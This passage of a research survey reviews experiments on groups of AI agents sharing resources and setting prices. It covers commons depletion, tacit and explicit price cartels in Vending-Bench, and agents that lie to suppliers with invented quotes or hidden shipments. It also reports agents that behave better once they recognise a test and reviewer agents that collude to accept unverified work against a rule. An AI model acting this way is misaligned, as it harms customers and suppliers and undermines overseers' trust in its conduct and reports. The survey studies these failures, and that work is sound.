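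Some newer models still fail at a similar task. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, gave four copies of one model a shared store of electricity. Each agent has to keep its own site supplied. A site has 7.25 kilowatt-hours to spare by day and needs 10 at night, so it is 2.75 short, and the group is 11 short. The store can hold 60 kilowatt-hours, begins half full and refills each round according to this rule:

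refill = r × S × (1 − S/K)

S is the amount in the store, K is its capacity and r is the speed of renewal. The refill is greatest when the store is half full, reaching 9.17 kilowatt-hours in the harshest condition. If the group keeps taking 11, the level drops and the refill shrinks to about 8.1 when 20 kilowatt-hours remain and 5.1 when 10 remain. The agents can prevent this by switching off flexible equipment or by giving the store some of their daytime surplus. At the start, the saving needed is less than half a kilowatt-hour per agent in each round.

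The researchers tested GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.3. All three models kept the store in good condition, with at most small shortfalls, as long as the maximum refill covered the group's needs. In the harshest setting, the agents practically emptied it within 24 rounds in 29 of 30 runs. They protected their early supply, which left them short later. At least 93% of the backup electricity they had to take from the grid came in the second half of the run.

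Selfishness alone doesn't explain this result, because Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that purely self-interested users would preserve the store if they gave enough weight to later rounds. The agents behaved like users who care too little about the future, although a poor understanding of the refill rule could produce the same behavior. Asking for more reasoning helped Gemini considerably but not GPT or Grok. The task was also harder than the ones Ostrom's communities often faced, because the agents couldn't talk or see what the others took.

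Letting agents make their own rules may not solve the problem either. In a successor to GovSim, *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents share a fishery, write rules as short computer programs and vote on them. A rule can penalise large catches, move resources between agents or expel a member. The agents readily drafted rules that would have saved the group by expelling someone, but they almost never passed them.

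A prepaid budget can create an incentive similar to that of a shared fish stock, although the budget doesn't replenish itself. A sub-agent scored on its own results benefits from everything it buys, but all the agents suffer if the account runs out of money. This suggests that a firm could lose far more than the price of the unnecessary purchases. Suppose the forecasting agent needs 20 dollars to finish the rent report, but the other agents have left only 5 of the original 100. Unless the firm adds money, it will have spent 95 dollars without getting a finished report.

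### Competing for computing power

Agents can overuse a computing quota in the same way. In one test by Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, five agents share a server that can supply 20 units of computing power per round. Each agent requests between 2 and 8 units. If the total exceeds 20, the server cuts every allocation:

allocation = request × (20 / total requests)²

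If all five agents request 4 units, each gets 4, but if they all request 8, the total is 40 and each gets only 2. The agents requested too much under all three prompts, even the one that made staying within the limit the main goal, though that prompt did reduce the waste. The evidence is thin, with three repetitions of five rounds for each prompt.

Huang and colleagues also had three agents, A, B and C, compete for one GPU. Each had a job with a six-hour stage and a four-hour stage, and only the first 20 hours were cheap. An agent that had just finished a stage could move another agent to the front of the queue. In four of six trials, A moved C to the front after finishing its own first stage, and sometimes explained that it was creating an ally. When moving another agent was free, A and C tended to use up the cheap hours, leaving B unable to finish.

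The researchers classify this as monopolisation, but the alliance also made better use of the GPU than the ordinary queue would have. Under the experiment's rules, taking turns would have used 18 cheap hours on everyone's first stage, and nobody would then have had enough cheap time, or enough money at the higher price, for the second. The queue would therefore have finished no jobs, while the alliance finished two. A firm that owned all three agents would prefer the alliance, though if B had a different owner, that owner would have reason to complain.

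Agents can also waste capacity by crowding into the same place. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, tested this with some of the newest models. In their main comparison, nine agents each have one job left and one chance to run it. Server A can take six jobs and server B can take two. All the agents see a record showing that A, which had been out of service, is working again, but none can see what the others choose. If *m* agents choose A and *b* choose B, then:

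jobs completed = min(m, 6) + min(b, 2)

The nine agents would complete eight jobs if seven chose A and two chose B. If all nine choose A, they complete only six. Even if each agent chose at random, picking A with probability 0.74, they would complete 7.40 jobs on average.

None of the five models did that well. GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 chose A almost every time and completed about six jobs. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite favoured the smaller server and completed 4.88. In a separate test, telling Luna and Haiku that nine agents were waiting did not end the crowding.

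The researchers then added a number to each agent's prompt without explaining what it was for. In some groups all nine agents got the same number, and in others each got a different one. The table gives the average number of jobs completed.

| Model | No number | Same number | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
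| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

The number evidently influenced the choices of Sol and Gemini, so different numbers spread the agents across the servers. Haiku needed an explicit rule. When the prompt told agents to choose B if their number was below 0.22 and A otherwise, both Haiku and Sol followed the rule and completed 7.46 jobs on average. Opus refused many of the requests that contained a number, so its result is hard to compare with the others.

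This is good evidence that copies of one model can make the same choice without agreeing to. But crowding does no harm when there is room or time to spare. All the agents could choose A without loss if only six jobs were waiting, or if they had a second chance to run them. The experiment involved no payments, but in a chain of purchases crowding could plausibly make a firm miss a deadline or pay for a more expensive server at the last minute. The firm might also be paying for computing time while its other agents wait for the late result.

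More capable agents won't necessarily be better at spreading out their use of a scarce resource. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, found that agents adapting to experience overloaded such a resource more often than agents that tried for it at random. But he used models of GPT-2's generation with a hand-written learning rule, so the result is weak evidence about current agents.

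The designers of these games choose how scarce the resource is and whether the agents can communicate. Failure rates in the games therefore don't measure how often similar failures occur in real deployments, where a developer might simply assign each job to a server.

In April 2026, Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues started eleven real coding agents on one API key, the credential that a model provider uses to identify and bill a customer (*HiveMind*, 2026). Connection errors stopped three of them partway through. Those three had each used about 45,000 tokens, the units of text that providers charge for, and left no finished work. The researchers believe all eleven would have succeeded if they had started five seconds apart.

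They then wrote a program that queues agents' requests and retries the ones that fail. In simulations with ten or more agents, it cut the share of agents that failed from 72–100% to 0–18%. Retrying made the biggest difference. Limiting simultaneous requests alone was not enough, since about 82% of agents still failed in one scenario. But these tests used scripted agents that gave up after one unrecoverable error, so real agents might fail less often without the program.

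### Sharing information at no cost

Agents on one team should have little trouble sharing information because, unlike electricity or GPU time, it isn't used up. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, tested this with groups of ten copies of one model. Each task required four pieces of information, most of which other agents held at first, and a public directory showed who had what. Sending a piece cost nothing, and the sender kept its own copy. Every agent was instructed to cooperate and maximise the whole group's revenue.

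A simple program that always asks, sends and submits completes about 204 tasks in 20 rounds. To find out why the models fell short, the researchers ran versions of the experiment in which software either made all the requests or answered all of them. The table gives the tasks completed as a percentage of the simple program's total.

| Model | Agents do everything | Software makes requests | Software answers requests |
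|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |

OpenAI's o3 did well once it no longer had to answer the other agents. Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini withheld information even though they gained nothing by it. They also found deliberate decisions not to help in the agents' private reasoning. The conclusion is less convincing for o3-mini, which answered about 95% of requests when the agents made the requests themselves. Its collapse under automated requests may be due more to the number of requests than to unwillingness to share.

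A small bonus for each truthful reply improved the results of models that had withheld information. Spelling out what to do on each turn roughly doubled the output of models that had struggled with the task itself.

Poor sharing between agents would probably lead a firm to pay for the same information more than once. If the research agent doesn't pass on a 2-dollar file, the forecasting agent may buy it again, and ten sub-agents could spend 20 dollars on ten copies. This too is an inference, since the agents in the experiment never bought information. The models are also from 2025, and newer ones may share more readily. The firm could avoid most duplicate purchases by having its payment software save every file to a common folder and check that folder before buying another.

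## Experiments on agents that raise prices together

If agents working for three strangers each sell similar rental listings for 2 dollars a file, they would all earn more by charging 4 dollars, but any one of them would earn even more by charging 3.90 while the others charge 4. Whether the high price lasts depends on how a seller weighs that quick gain against lower profits once its rivals respond. Economists worked out the condition for this in human cartels, and it provides a benchmark for experiments in which language models set prices.

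### When a high price can last

Suppose two sellers set prices simultaneously in each period, without knowing when the market will end. In any period, a seller earns M if both charge the monopoly price, which maximises their joint profit. It earns D if it undercuts a rival charging the monopoly price. It earns N if both charge the competitive price, at which neither can gain by changing its price alone. Both sellers plan to charge the monopoly price until one undercuts, and the competitive price from then on.

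The discount factor, δ, is what a dollar of next period's profit is worth to a seller today, so it lies between 0 and 1. A seller that never undercuts earns M in every period, which is worth M/(1 − δ) in total. A seller that undercuts earns D once and N from then on, which is worth D + δN/(1 − δ). Keeping the high price pays at least as well when

δ ≥ (D − M) / (D − N)

The numerator is the one-time gain from undercutting. The denominator is that gain plus the profit lost in each later period, so the more a price war would cost, the less patience the sellers need.

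Many of the experiments use the same simple market. Each seller offers one product, which costs 1 dollar a unit to make. Customers regard the products as similar but not identical, and they can also buy nothing. The share of customers who choose seller 1 is:

share = exp((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [exp((2 − p₁)/0.25) + exp((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two prices, 2 stands for the quality of the products, 0.25 for how different they are, and the final 1 for the option of buying nothing. Economists call this logit demand. With 1,000 potential customers, it gives these results in dollars:

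| Situation | Price | Units sold by one seller | Its profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 1.473 | 471 | 223 (N) |
| Both charge the monopoly price | 1.925 | 365 | 337 (M) |
| One undercuts as profitably as it can | 1.662 | 622 | 412 (D) |
| The rival it undercuts | 1.925 | 217 | 201 |

The threshold is (412 − 337) / (412 − 223), or about 0.4. A seller should keep the high price if a dollar next period is worth more than about 40 cents to it now. This threshold is low for an agent that can change its price every day, because such an agent has little reason to discount tomorrow's profit unless it expects the market to close or its rivals to leave.

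The bar rises with the number of sellers, because an undercutter can take customers from more rivals. The same calculation for larger markets gives:

| Sellers | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Lowest δ that sustains the monopoly price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.473 | 1.925 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 1.370 | 2.000 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 1.331 | 2.054 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.312 | 2.097 | 0.62 |

Even five sellers don't need to be very patient to sustain a high price, but the condition only shows that the price can last once they have reached it. Charging the competitive price forever is also an equilibrium, and sellers that can't talk have to find a common high price by trial and error. In theory, a known closing date makes the high price unsustainable. No seller has a reason to keep the price up on the last day, so none has anything to lose by undercutting the day before, and so on back to the first day.

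### From learning programs to language models

In 2020 Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello tested this market with Q-learning programs. Each program starts with no knowledge of economics, tries different prices and keeps a running estimate of the profit from each. Pairs of these programs ended up charging more than the competitive price without exchanging messages. When a rival undercut them, they cut their prices and then returned to the high price, which resembles the threat in the theory. Other researchers have argued that some results of this kind come from programs that stopped trying new prices too soon.

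Language models have already learned a good deal about prices before an experiment begins. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) recounts how Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put GPT-4 agents into the same two-seller market. The instructions asked each agent to maximise long-run profit and did not mention coordination. Each agent could see recent prices and its own results, and wrote itself short notes for the next period. Prices rose above the competitive level within a few dozen periods. Seemingly harmless changes to the wording of the instructions affected how far prices rose, and the agents' notes often mentioned wanting to avoid price wars.

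These first experiments made collusion about as easy as possible. They had only two sellers, which ran the same model with much the same instructions and could see each other's prices. A buyer of listings is more likely to face several sellers with different software and different aims.

### More sellers, or less patient ones

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) changed these conditions one at a time in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*. Most of their sellers ran DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model. Each agent saw its own price, sales and profit but not the demand formula. The researchers made agents patient or short-sighted by telling them to maximise profit over a longer or shorter period.

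| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two short-sighted | about 0% |
| Two, one with less data on past prices | 7% |
| One patient, one Q-learning program that keeps adapting | 8% |
| One patient, one Q-learning program with a frozen strategy | 2% |
| Two patient, one a larger model than the other | 21% |
| Three patient | 36% |
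| Four patient | 11% |
| Five patient | 3% |

The formula correctly predicts the direction in which patience changes prices, but it predicts the size of the change poorly. In the two-seller market above, a seller with a discount factor of 0.3 gains by undercutting however patient its rival is, and a rival that knows this has little reason to keep its own price up. The mixed pair should therefore have competed fully, yet its price stayed 10% too high. The result for data also makes sense, because a seller can't threaten to answer a price cut it doesn't see.

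Adding a third seller raised the agents' price increase over the competitive level from 22% to 36%, even though collusion should get harder with more sellers. In the standard market, a third seller lowers the competitive price and raises the monopoly price, so the possible increase grows from 31% to 46%. Three agents that manage to coordinate can therefore raise prices further than two, though they took longer to coordinate. With five agents, stable collusion never appeared during the experiment.

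When one seller used a model with 32 billion parameters and the other used one with 14 billion, the larger model tended to set the price and the smaller one tended to follow. Their final prices were almost as high as those of two sellers with models of equal size. If this holds more widely, a market in which one seller has a much better agent isn't necessarily more competitive.

At 36% above the competitive price, the ten 2-dollar files in the rent report would cost 27.20 dollars instead of 20. But the percentages come from one model family, and the results depend heavily on which model is used.

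### Four model families in one market

Lee ran the standard market with four sellers and cheap models from four companies: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-nano and a DeepSeek Flash model. All had their reasoning turned off or down to the minimum. They couldn't communicate, and their instructions didn't mention rivals' strategies. Each combination played 20 runs of 200 periods. Lee measures collusion by how much of the extra monopoly profit the sellers captured:

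collusion index = (average profit − N) / (M − N)

The index is 0 at the competitive profit and 1 at the monopoly profit. The table gives averages over the last 50 periods of each run. A run counts as settled if its prices had almost stopped changing. The competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05.

| Sellers | Collusion index | Average price | Settled runs, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
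| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 |

Four copies of Claude usually settled on a single price within 15 periods and kept it. In half of the DeepSeek markets, sellers undercut each other by one cent at a time until prices were about competitive, while in the rest prices stopped well above that level. DeepSeek's average price was 13% above the competitive level, close to the 11% that Keppo and colleagues found with four DeepSeek sellers. This suggests that the drop-off they found at four sellers may partly reflect their choice of model, since four copies of Claude could usually maintain a single price.

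The GPT markets had a low index because most of them drifted to around 3 dollars, far above the monopoly price, where the sellers lost so many customers that they earned less than they would have at the competitive price. The agents followed one another's last move, and their notes contained no profit calculations. Four of the Gemini markets failed in a similar way. Every Gemini seller opened at exactly 3.00, and in those markets all four sellers stayed there, earning less than half the competitive profit. The agents described this as stable cooperation. Buyers pay the same 3 dollars whether the sellers are colluding or confused, so the price is worth checking alongside any index of collusion.

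Lee concludes that mixing models doesn't reduce collusion by itself, and that the result depends on which models take part. Markets with Gemini came out above the average of their single-model counterparts, because Gemini starts high and stops high. The market with one of each model came out far below the average of its counterparts. Overall, mixed and single-model markets showed no clear difference. The claims about particular mixtures are less certain than they sound, because Lee tested seven and none of the differences is statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The evidence for differences among the single-model markets is much stronger.

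In mixed markets, DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Gemini kept prices up, but its rivals charged a few cents less and took some of its customers. Once prices had settled, Gemini responded to only about one in five new undercuts. A firm whose selling agent earns less than its rivals' agents might therefore be running the one that keeps everyone's prices up.

### Talking, and taking the same advice

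None of these sellers could send messages. Huang and colleagues, who ran the GPU and server experiments described earlier, also ran a market in which sellers drifted into high prices without any explicit way to coordinate. They report that warnings against collusion were often not enough when high prices remained profitable. Agrawal and colleagues (2025) found that sellers colluded more when they could message one another in a simulated double auction, where buyers and sellers both post offers. This is to be expected, since talking removes the hardest step, settling on the same high price.

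Rivals can also coordinate through a common set of instructions. Many developers now have a language model repeatedly rewrite an agent's instructions to improve its results. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, Tian (2026) did this for two competing sellers. After each round of simulated markets, an optimising model read the full records and revised the single set of instructions that both sellers used. Tian explicitly barred the model from turning these instructions into a secret channel.

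Within three rounds, the text contained general advice such as keeping a stable discount relative to the rival and avoiding ties. Prices became steadier and each seller's profit moved closer to its monopoly level, and the same pattern appeared in markets that were not used during optimisation. Total profit did not rise significantly. The sellers were already charging more than the competitive price before any optimisation, so the new text seems to have made an existing pattern steadier more than it created one. The statistical evidence is also modest because it comes from a single comparison between the first and last rounds.

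The shared text matters because two rival shops wouldn't normally give their records to one adviser and follow its joint recommendations. If two human managers did so, a competition authority might well take an interest. Two shops could end up in nearly the same position by renting pricing agents from one vendor that tuned its standard instructions on data from all its customers. Tian's experiment models that case better than it models two firms that each optimise their own agent, because an optimiser working for one seller would have good reason to suggest undercutting the other.

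### A year of vending machines

In the pricing games, an agent chooses only one number per period. *Vending-Bench 2*, from the agent-testing company Andon Labs, puts a model in charge of a simulated vending machine in San Francisco with 500 dollars and one year to make money. The model has to find suppliers, negotiate by email, stock the machine, set prices and deal with complaints. Its score is its final bank balance. In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location. They can email and trade with one another, but Andon scores each one separately.

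Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel there in February 2026. According to the fan site Claude World, the model persuaded all three rivals, which ran Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3 for water. Claude World and Futurism both quote the model as writing, "My pricing coordination worked!"

Results in the next rounds varied by model. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 won in April with clean tactics, but it relied on a post by Sam Altman, the head of the company that makes GPT-5.5. In May, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 still took part in price cartels, but less than earlier models. The trend then reversed with Claude Fable 5, which was the only model to start price collusion when it met Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, according to Andon Labs'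 *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. In Andon's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12, though with so few runs, chance could explain the gap. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more opportunities to propose a deal, but a larger share of its emails concerned coordination too.

The July round matched Claude Opus 5 with GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The agents knew that their rivals were AI systems but saw only human pseudonyms. They could send complaints to a "management" address. Management always replied that it had received the report and might or might not act, but it never acted. Сизов (2026), in *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*, retells one episode from a TechCrunch story. The agents were buying drinks at $1.50, and Sol suggested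 that nobody sell below $2.15. After the others agreed, Sol charged $2.14, and Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight. When Opus matched that price, Sol asked management to punish it for breaking the agreement.

Undercutting by one cent was enough because bottles of water in neighbouring machines are practically the same product. In the logit market, by contrast, some customers stay with the more expensive seller. If all customers go to the cheapest machine, three sellers sharing a price of 2.15 each earn a third of 65 cents per bottle sold at the location, while an undercutter earns the whole 64 cents. Assuming a price war would wipe out the profit altogether, the condition gives a threshold discount factor of about 0.66. The discount factor of an agent that can change its price every day should be well above that for most of a year, so impatience is a poor explanation for Sol's move.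 Sol may have expected the others to cheat anyway, or to forgive the undercutting. A stricter theorist could argue that the agreement should never have existed, because the closing date was fixed.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 5 itself proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its arena games. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that it also broke 11 truces, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi. Opus 5 noted that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but later proposed price floors and a division of products among the sellers anyway. Dividing up products can harm customers as much as a price agreement does, because each seller then has no competitor for what it sells. In an earlier experiment by Lin and colleagues (2024), two language-model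 sellers that couldn't communicate arrived at this arrangement on their own, each withdrawing from the product that the other could make more cheaply.

In September, Andon ran three newer models in four arena games, and none colluded. Claude Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times. GPT-6 Sol won three of the games, and Grok 4.7 finished just behind Opus.

All three found other ways to cheat, mostly at their suppliers' expense. In a solo run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous one had charged those lower amounts. GPT-6 Sol also invented a competing quote, and it kept goods that suppliers had forgotten to charge for. Grok wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments into its notes. Andon counts a false price as a lie only if the agent had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made up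 the number. If a firm used the September models for both buying and selling, they might be less likely to fix prices against its customers, but its suppliers would still have reason to distrust them.

Press reports sometimes mixed up the solo and arena results. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) gave Opus 5's balance in the contest as 11,182 dollars, which is its average when it ran a machine alone. In the July arena, according to TechFeed, it finished second with about 7,000. The two kinds of balance compare as follows, in dollars:

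| Model | Arena round | Average alone | In the arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 9,619 | about 7,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 11,182 | about 7,000 |
| GPT-6 Sol | September | 14,428 | 10,530 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September | 9,235 | 8,094 |
| Grok 4.7 | September | 10,537 | 7,930 |

Every model earned less with competitors nearby than it did alone. Opus 5 lost the largest share of its solo income, despite its cartels. The July sellers ended with a total of about 17,600 dollars, including Kimi K3's 3,200, while the September sellers, who didn't collude, ended with about 26,600. The September models are better at running the business, so the difference doesn't prove that honest pricing earns more, but it does show that balances are a poor measure of collusion. A proper measure would compare the prices customers paid with the competitive price, as in the simpler games.

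It is also hard to tell from the arena whether a model has improved, because the opponents change from round to round and a cartel needs at least two willing members. Opus 5.5 might have faced fewer tempting proposals than Opus 5 did. The instructions may also matter. When Claude Mythos Preview played, its prompt threatened less profitable agents with shutdown, according to *Andon Labs*, a page of notes on Anthropic's safety documentation. Such a threat could push an agent towards tactics it would otherwise avoid, and few real deployments would include one.

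### Whether the agents recognise the test

A model that knows it is being tested might refuse to join a cartel in the test but join one in a real market. By November at least one model clearly recognised Vending-Bench. In a solo run, Claude Fable 5.2 recalled that the benchmark's paper gave each product a reference price, a base level of sales and a sensitivity to price, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report on a post by Andon. The model suspected that failing suppliers and complaining customers were part of the test, with some reason, since the benchmark's public description mentions both. It placed small orders, haggled weakly, paid about 40% more for the same goods and came twelfth with 9,628 dollars. Andon attributes only part of that result to the model's caution.

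Recognizing a test can change an agent's conduct as well as its profits. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick, tentative experiment on cheating at set tasks. When one added line said that the environment was a benchmark of agent behavior, the share of attempts in which Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut fell from 34% to 7%. The same line barely affected its predecessor, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%.

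Test awareness doesn't explain September's result very well. During safety audits, Anthropic searched its models' internal workings for cases in which awareness of a test shaped a real choice. It found them in 36% of transcripts for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5 (discussed in cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). A difference that small is unlikely to explain why Opus 5 colluded in all six of its games and Opus 5.5 never did. Opus 5.5 also kept lying to suppliers, which would be odd if it were trying to look good on a test, though it might have seen a price cartel as more obviously part of one. For Fable 5.2 and later models, a clean record in the arena would be much weaker evidence.

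### Robust or fragile?

Some evidence suggests that collusion is robust. Models from several companies colluded when given only an instruction to maximise long-run profit, a list of recent prices and a few dozen periods. Keppo and colleagues found the same general pattern when they repeated their tests with GPT-5-mini. Giving sellers different software doesn't reliably prevent collusion either, as shown by Lee's mixed markets and a two-seller game run by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues. In that game, GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash played against copies of themselves or one another, and the mixed pairs colluded about as much as the matching ones.

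Those who call this collusion fragile can point out that most of the experiments leave out the conditions that make real cartels difficult, such as sudden cost increases, new sellers, and secret discounts for large customers. When researchers added a complication, prices usually fell. The vending agents broke their own agreements within days when they could gain a cent.

Records from real markets, where the software was older and simpler, give some support to both sides. Assad and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations and found that where two stations competed, margins rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. However, Brown and MacKay (2023) found that prices can rise for all sellers when only some have faster pricing technology.

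The two readings conflict less when applied to specific sellers. Two or three patient sellers that can see one another's prices are a real danger to a buyer, particularly if they run models like the Claude and Gemini versions Lee tested. The danger shrinks when a seller joins that is short-sighted or can't follow the others' prices, and it was small with five DeepSeek sellers. Five sellers may not be enough to keep it small with other models, since four copies of Claude easily raised prices together.

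An agent's refusal to form a cartel may also be less reassuring than it seems. Opus 5.5 turned down explicit collusion, but tacit collusion involves no proposal that a model could recognise and reject. The Claude sellers in Lee's markets never agreed to anything. They noticed that prices were stable and left them alone. An agent could do the same without breaking a rule against price-fixing. The firm buying listings would see three similar prices from sellers that had never contacted each other, and would have no message to show a regulator.

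## Tests of what sustains collusion and what ends it

A high price can last because rivals would punish any seller that undercut it, or because no seller has tried undercutting. The buyer pays the same either way, but one cheaper seller would be likely to bring the price down only in the second case. Most pricing experiments measure only how high prices go, which doesn't distinguish the two cases.

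### Forcing one seller to cheat

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, test for enforcement, a response by rivals that makes it unprofitable to undercut a collusive price. They copy a running market, including each agent's history, its notes and the random numbers it will use. In the copy, they force one seller to cut its price by 10% for one period. They then let both markets continue and compare the rival's next price in each.

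Suppose both sellers charge 1.81 dollars and the forced cut takes one of them to 1.63. In the unaltered market, the rival charges 1.81 in the next period. If it charges 1.63 in the copy, it has matched the whole 18-cent cut, which counts as a response of 1:

response = (rival's price in the original − rival's price in the copy) / size of the forced cut

A seller that lowers its price after a rival does isn't necessarily punishing the rival, because even a seller that cares only about its current profit would lower its price somewhat. In this market, it would match 29% to 44% of the rival's cut, which means charging about 1.73 to 1.76. Tran and Yu therefore look for a stronger response, and they also check whether the rival ends up worse off for having cut its price.

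The demand formula used in the earlier pricing experiments shows how matching can deter a price cut. With 1,000 potential customers, each seller earns 328 dollars a period when both charge 1.81. A seller that cuts its price to 1.63 for one period earns 367 dollars in that period, and it keeps the extra 39 dollars if the rival ignores the cut. If the rival charges 1.63 in the next period, when the undercutter has gone back to 1.81, the undercutter earns only 230 dollars in that period, a loss of 98 dollars that outweighs the earlier gain.

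In the pricing game, Q-learning programs punish a seller that undercuts them by cutting their own prices about 1.3 times as much, and undercutting loses money. Of nine language-model agents that had instructions but no special training, only GPT-5.2 clearly punished. It matched the 10% cut in full, yet it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. Many of the other agents seemed to follow rules of thumb tied to the particular numbers they were shown. When the researchers multiplied the currency unit by ten, which should leave relative prices unchanged, six of the seven open-model agents tested this way moved to a different price level.

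Tran and Yu also trained a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward, in this case profit. The pricing it learned depended on its training partner. When trained against copies of itself, the model learned a fixed markup close to the competitive one. It learned to keep prices high against a rival that copied its last price, because the rival would match any cut. When the rival repeatedly undercut the monopoly price by 10% to 25%, the model learned to match the cuts.

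The researchers then paired the trained sellers with their own copies. Sellers trained against the copying rival and those trained against the cheating rival both charged about twice their cost and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit. In the first group, a seller could raise its profit by cutting its price 10%, because neither copy responded to the cut. In the second group, sellers enforced the high price in four of nine training runs, which differed only in their random numbers. Even in those four runs the enforcement was weak, and cuts of up to 5% could raise profit although the rival matched them. Nine runs of a tiny model are weak evidence of how often commercial agents enforce prices, but they show that markets with the same prices and profits can differ in whether sellers enforce those prices.

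### Habits and cartels need different remedies

When sellers keep prices high out of habit, ordinary competition can bring them down. A new seller can charge less without facing retaliation, and an existing seller can gain by trying lower prices. Sometimes the habit costs the seller money too, as it did for the GPT-5-nano agents whose prices drifted to 3 dollars in Lee's experiment. Their owners would want to correct them even if no customer complained.

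More capable agents may not end collusion when sellers enforce the price by matching cuts, because such an agent could notice sooner that its rival matches every cut and conclude that it should leave its price alone. A remedy then has to change that response or its consequences, for instance by delaying sellers' access to one another's prices, penalising high prices, or bringing in a seller the others can't deter.

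The audit is easiest to run in a simulation. For a deployed agent, Tran and Yu suggest building a replica of its market or comparing forced price cuts across similar markets, which would give less precise results. A firm buying rental listings could do neither without the sellers' help, but it could ask a new supplier for a lower price and see whether the others follow. It wouldn't know what the others would have charged otherwise.

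### Agents that approve each other's work

Reviewing agents can collude without setting any prices. *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (Shi, Zhang and Yang, 2026) presents a game designed to study this. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the game in detail and uses it for its own experiments.

Two agents work together for ten episodes and remember the earlier ones. In each episode, both complete a task, such as finding a bug in some code, then exchange messages and decide whether to accept each other's work. The rule lets an agent accept only after reading the other's complete work log. But a log usually has 3,000 to 17,000 characters, and an agent can send only about 1,000 in total, so the rule requires both agents to reject.

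Agents earn more by accepting work that lacks a raw log than by following the rule to reject it. An agent earns 10 points for correctly judging whether the other agent did its task properly, and in Luo and colleagues' tests the work was correct 87% of the time. Accepting without the log therefore earns 8.7 points on average, while rejecting earns 1.3. An agent that follows the rule is repeatedly told that it was wrong. In one run, an agent wrote in its private notes, "I shouldn't automatically reject when the raw log is missing", and began to accept such work.

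Both agents eventually accepted unverified work in 93.6% of runs across the ten models that Shi and colleagues tested, but never in the first episode. On a subset of tasks that Luo and colleagues analysed, the share of episodes in which both agents accepted ranged from 14% for Gemma 4 31B to 85% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Claude Opus 4.6, which did its own tasks best, reached 82%. Good work makes the problem worse in one respect, because a reviewer earns more by not checking when its partner is right more often.

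This behavior can be called collusion because the agents gain by jointly breaking a rule they were given, and some faulty work gets through as a result. One could object that the rule is impossible to satisfy, that most of the accepted work is good, and that many employers would prefer a sensible exception to endless rejections. The more worrying question is whether the agents go back to following the rule once the reason for breaking it has gone.

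### Trying to undo collusion

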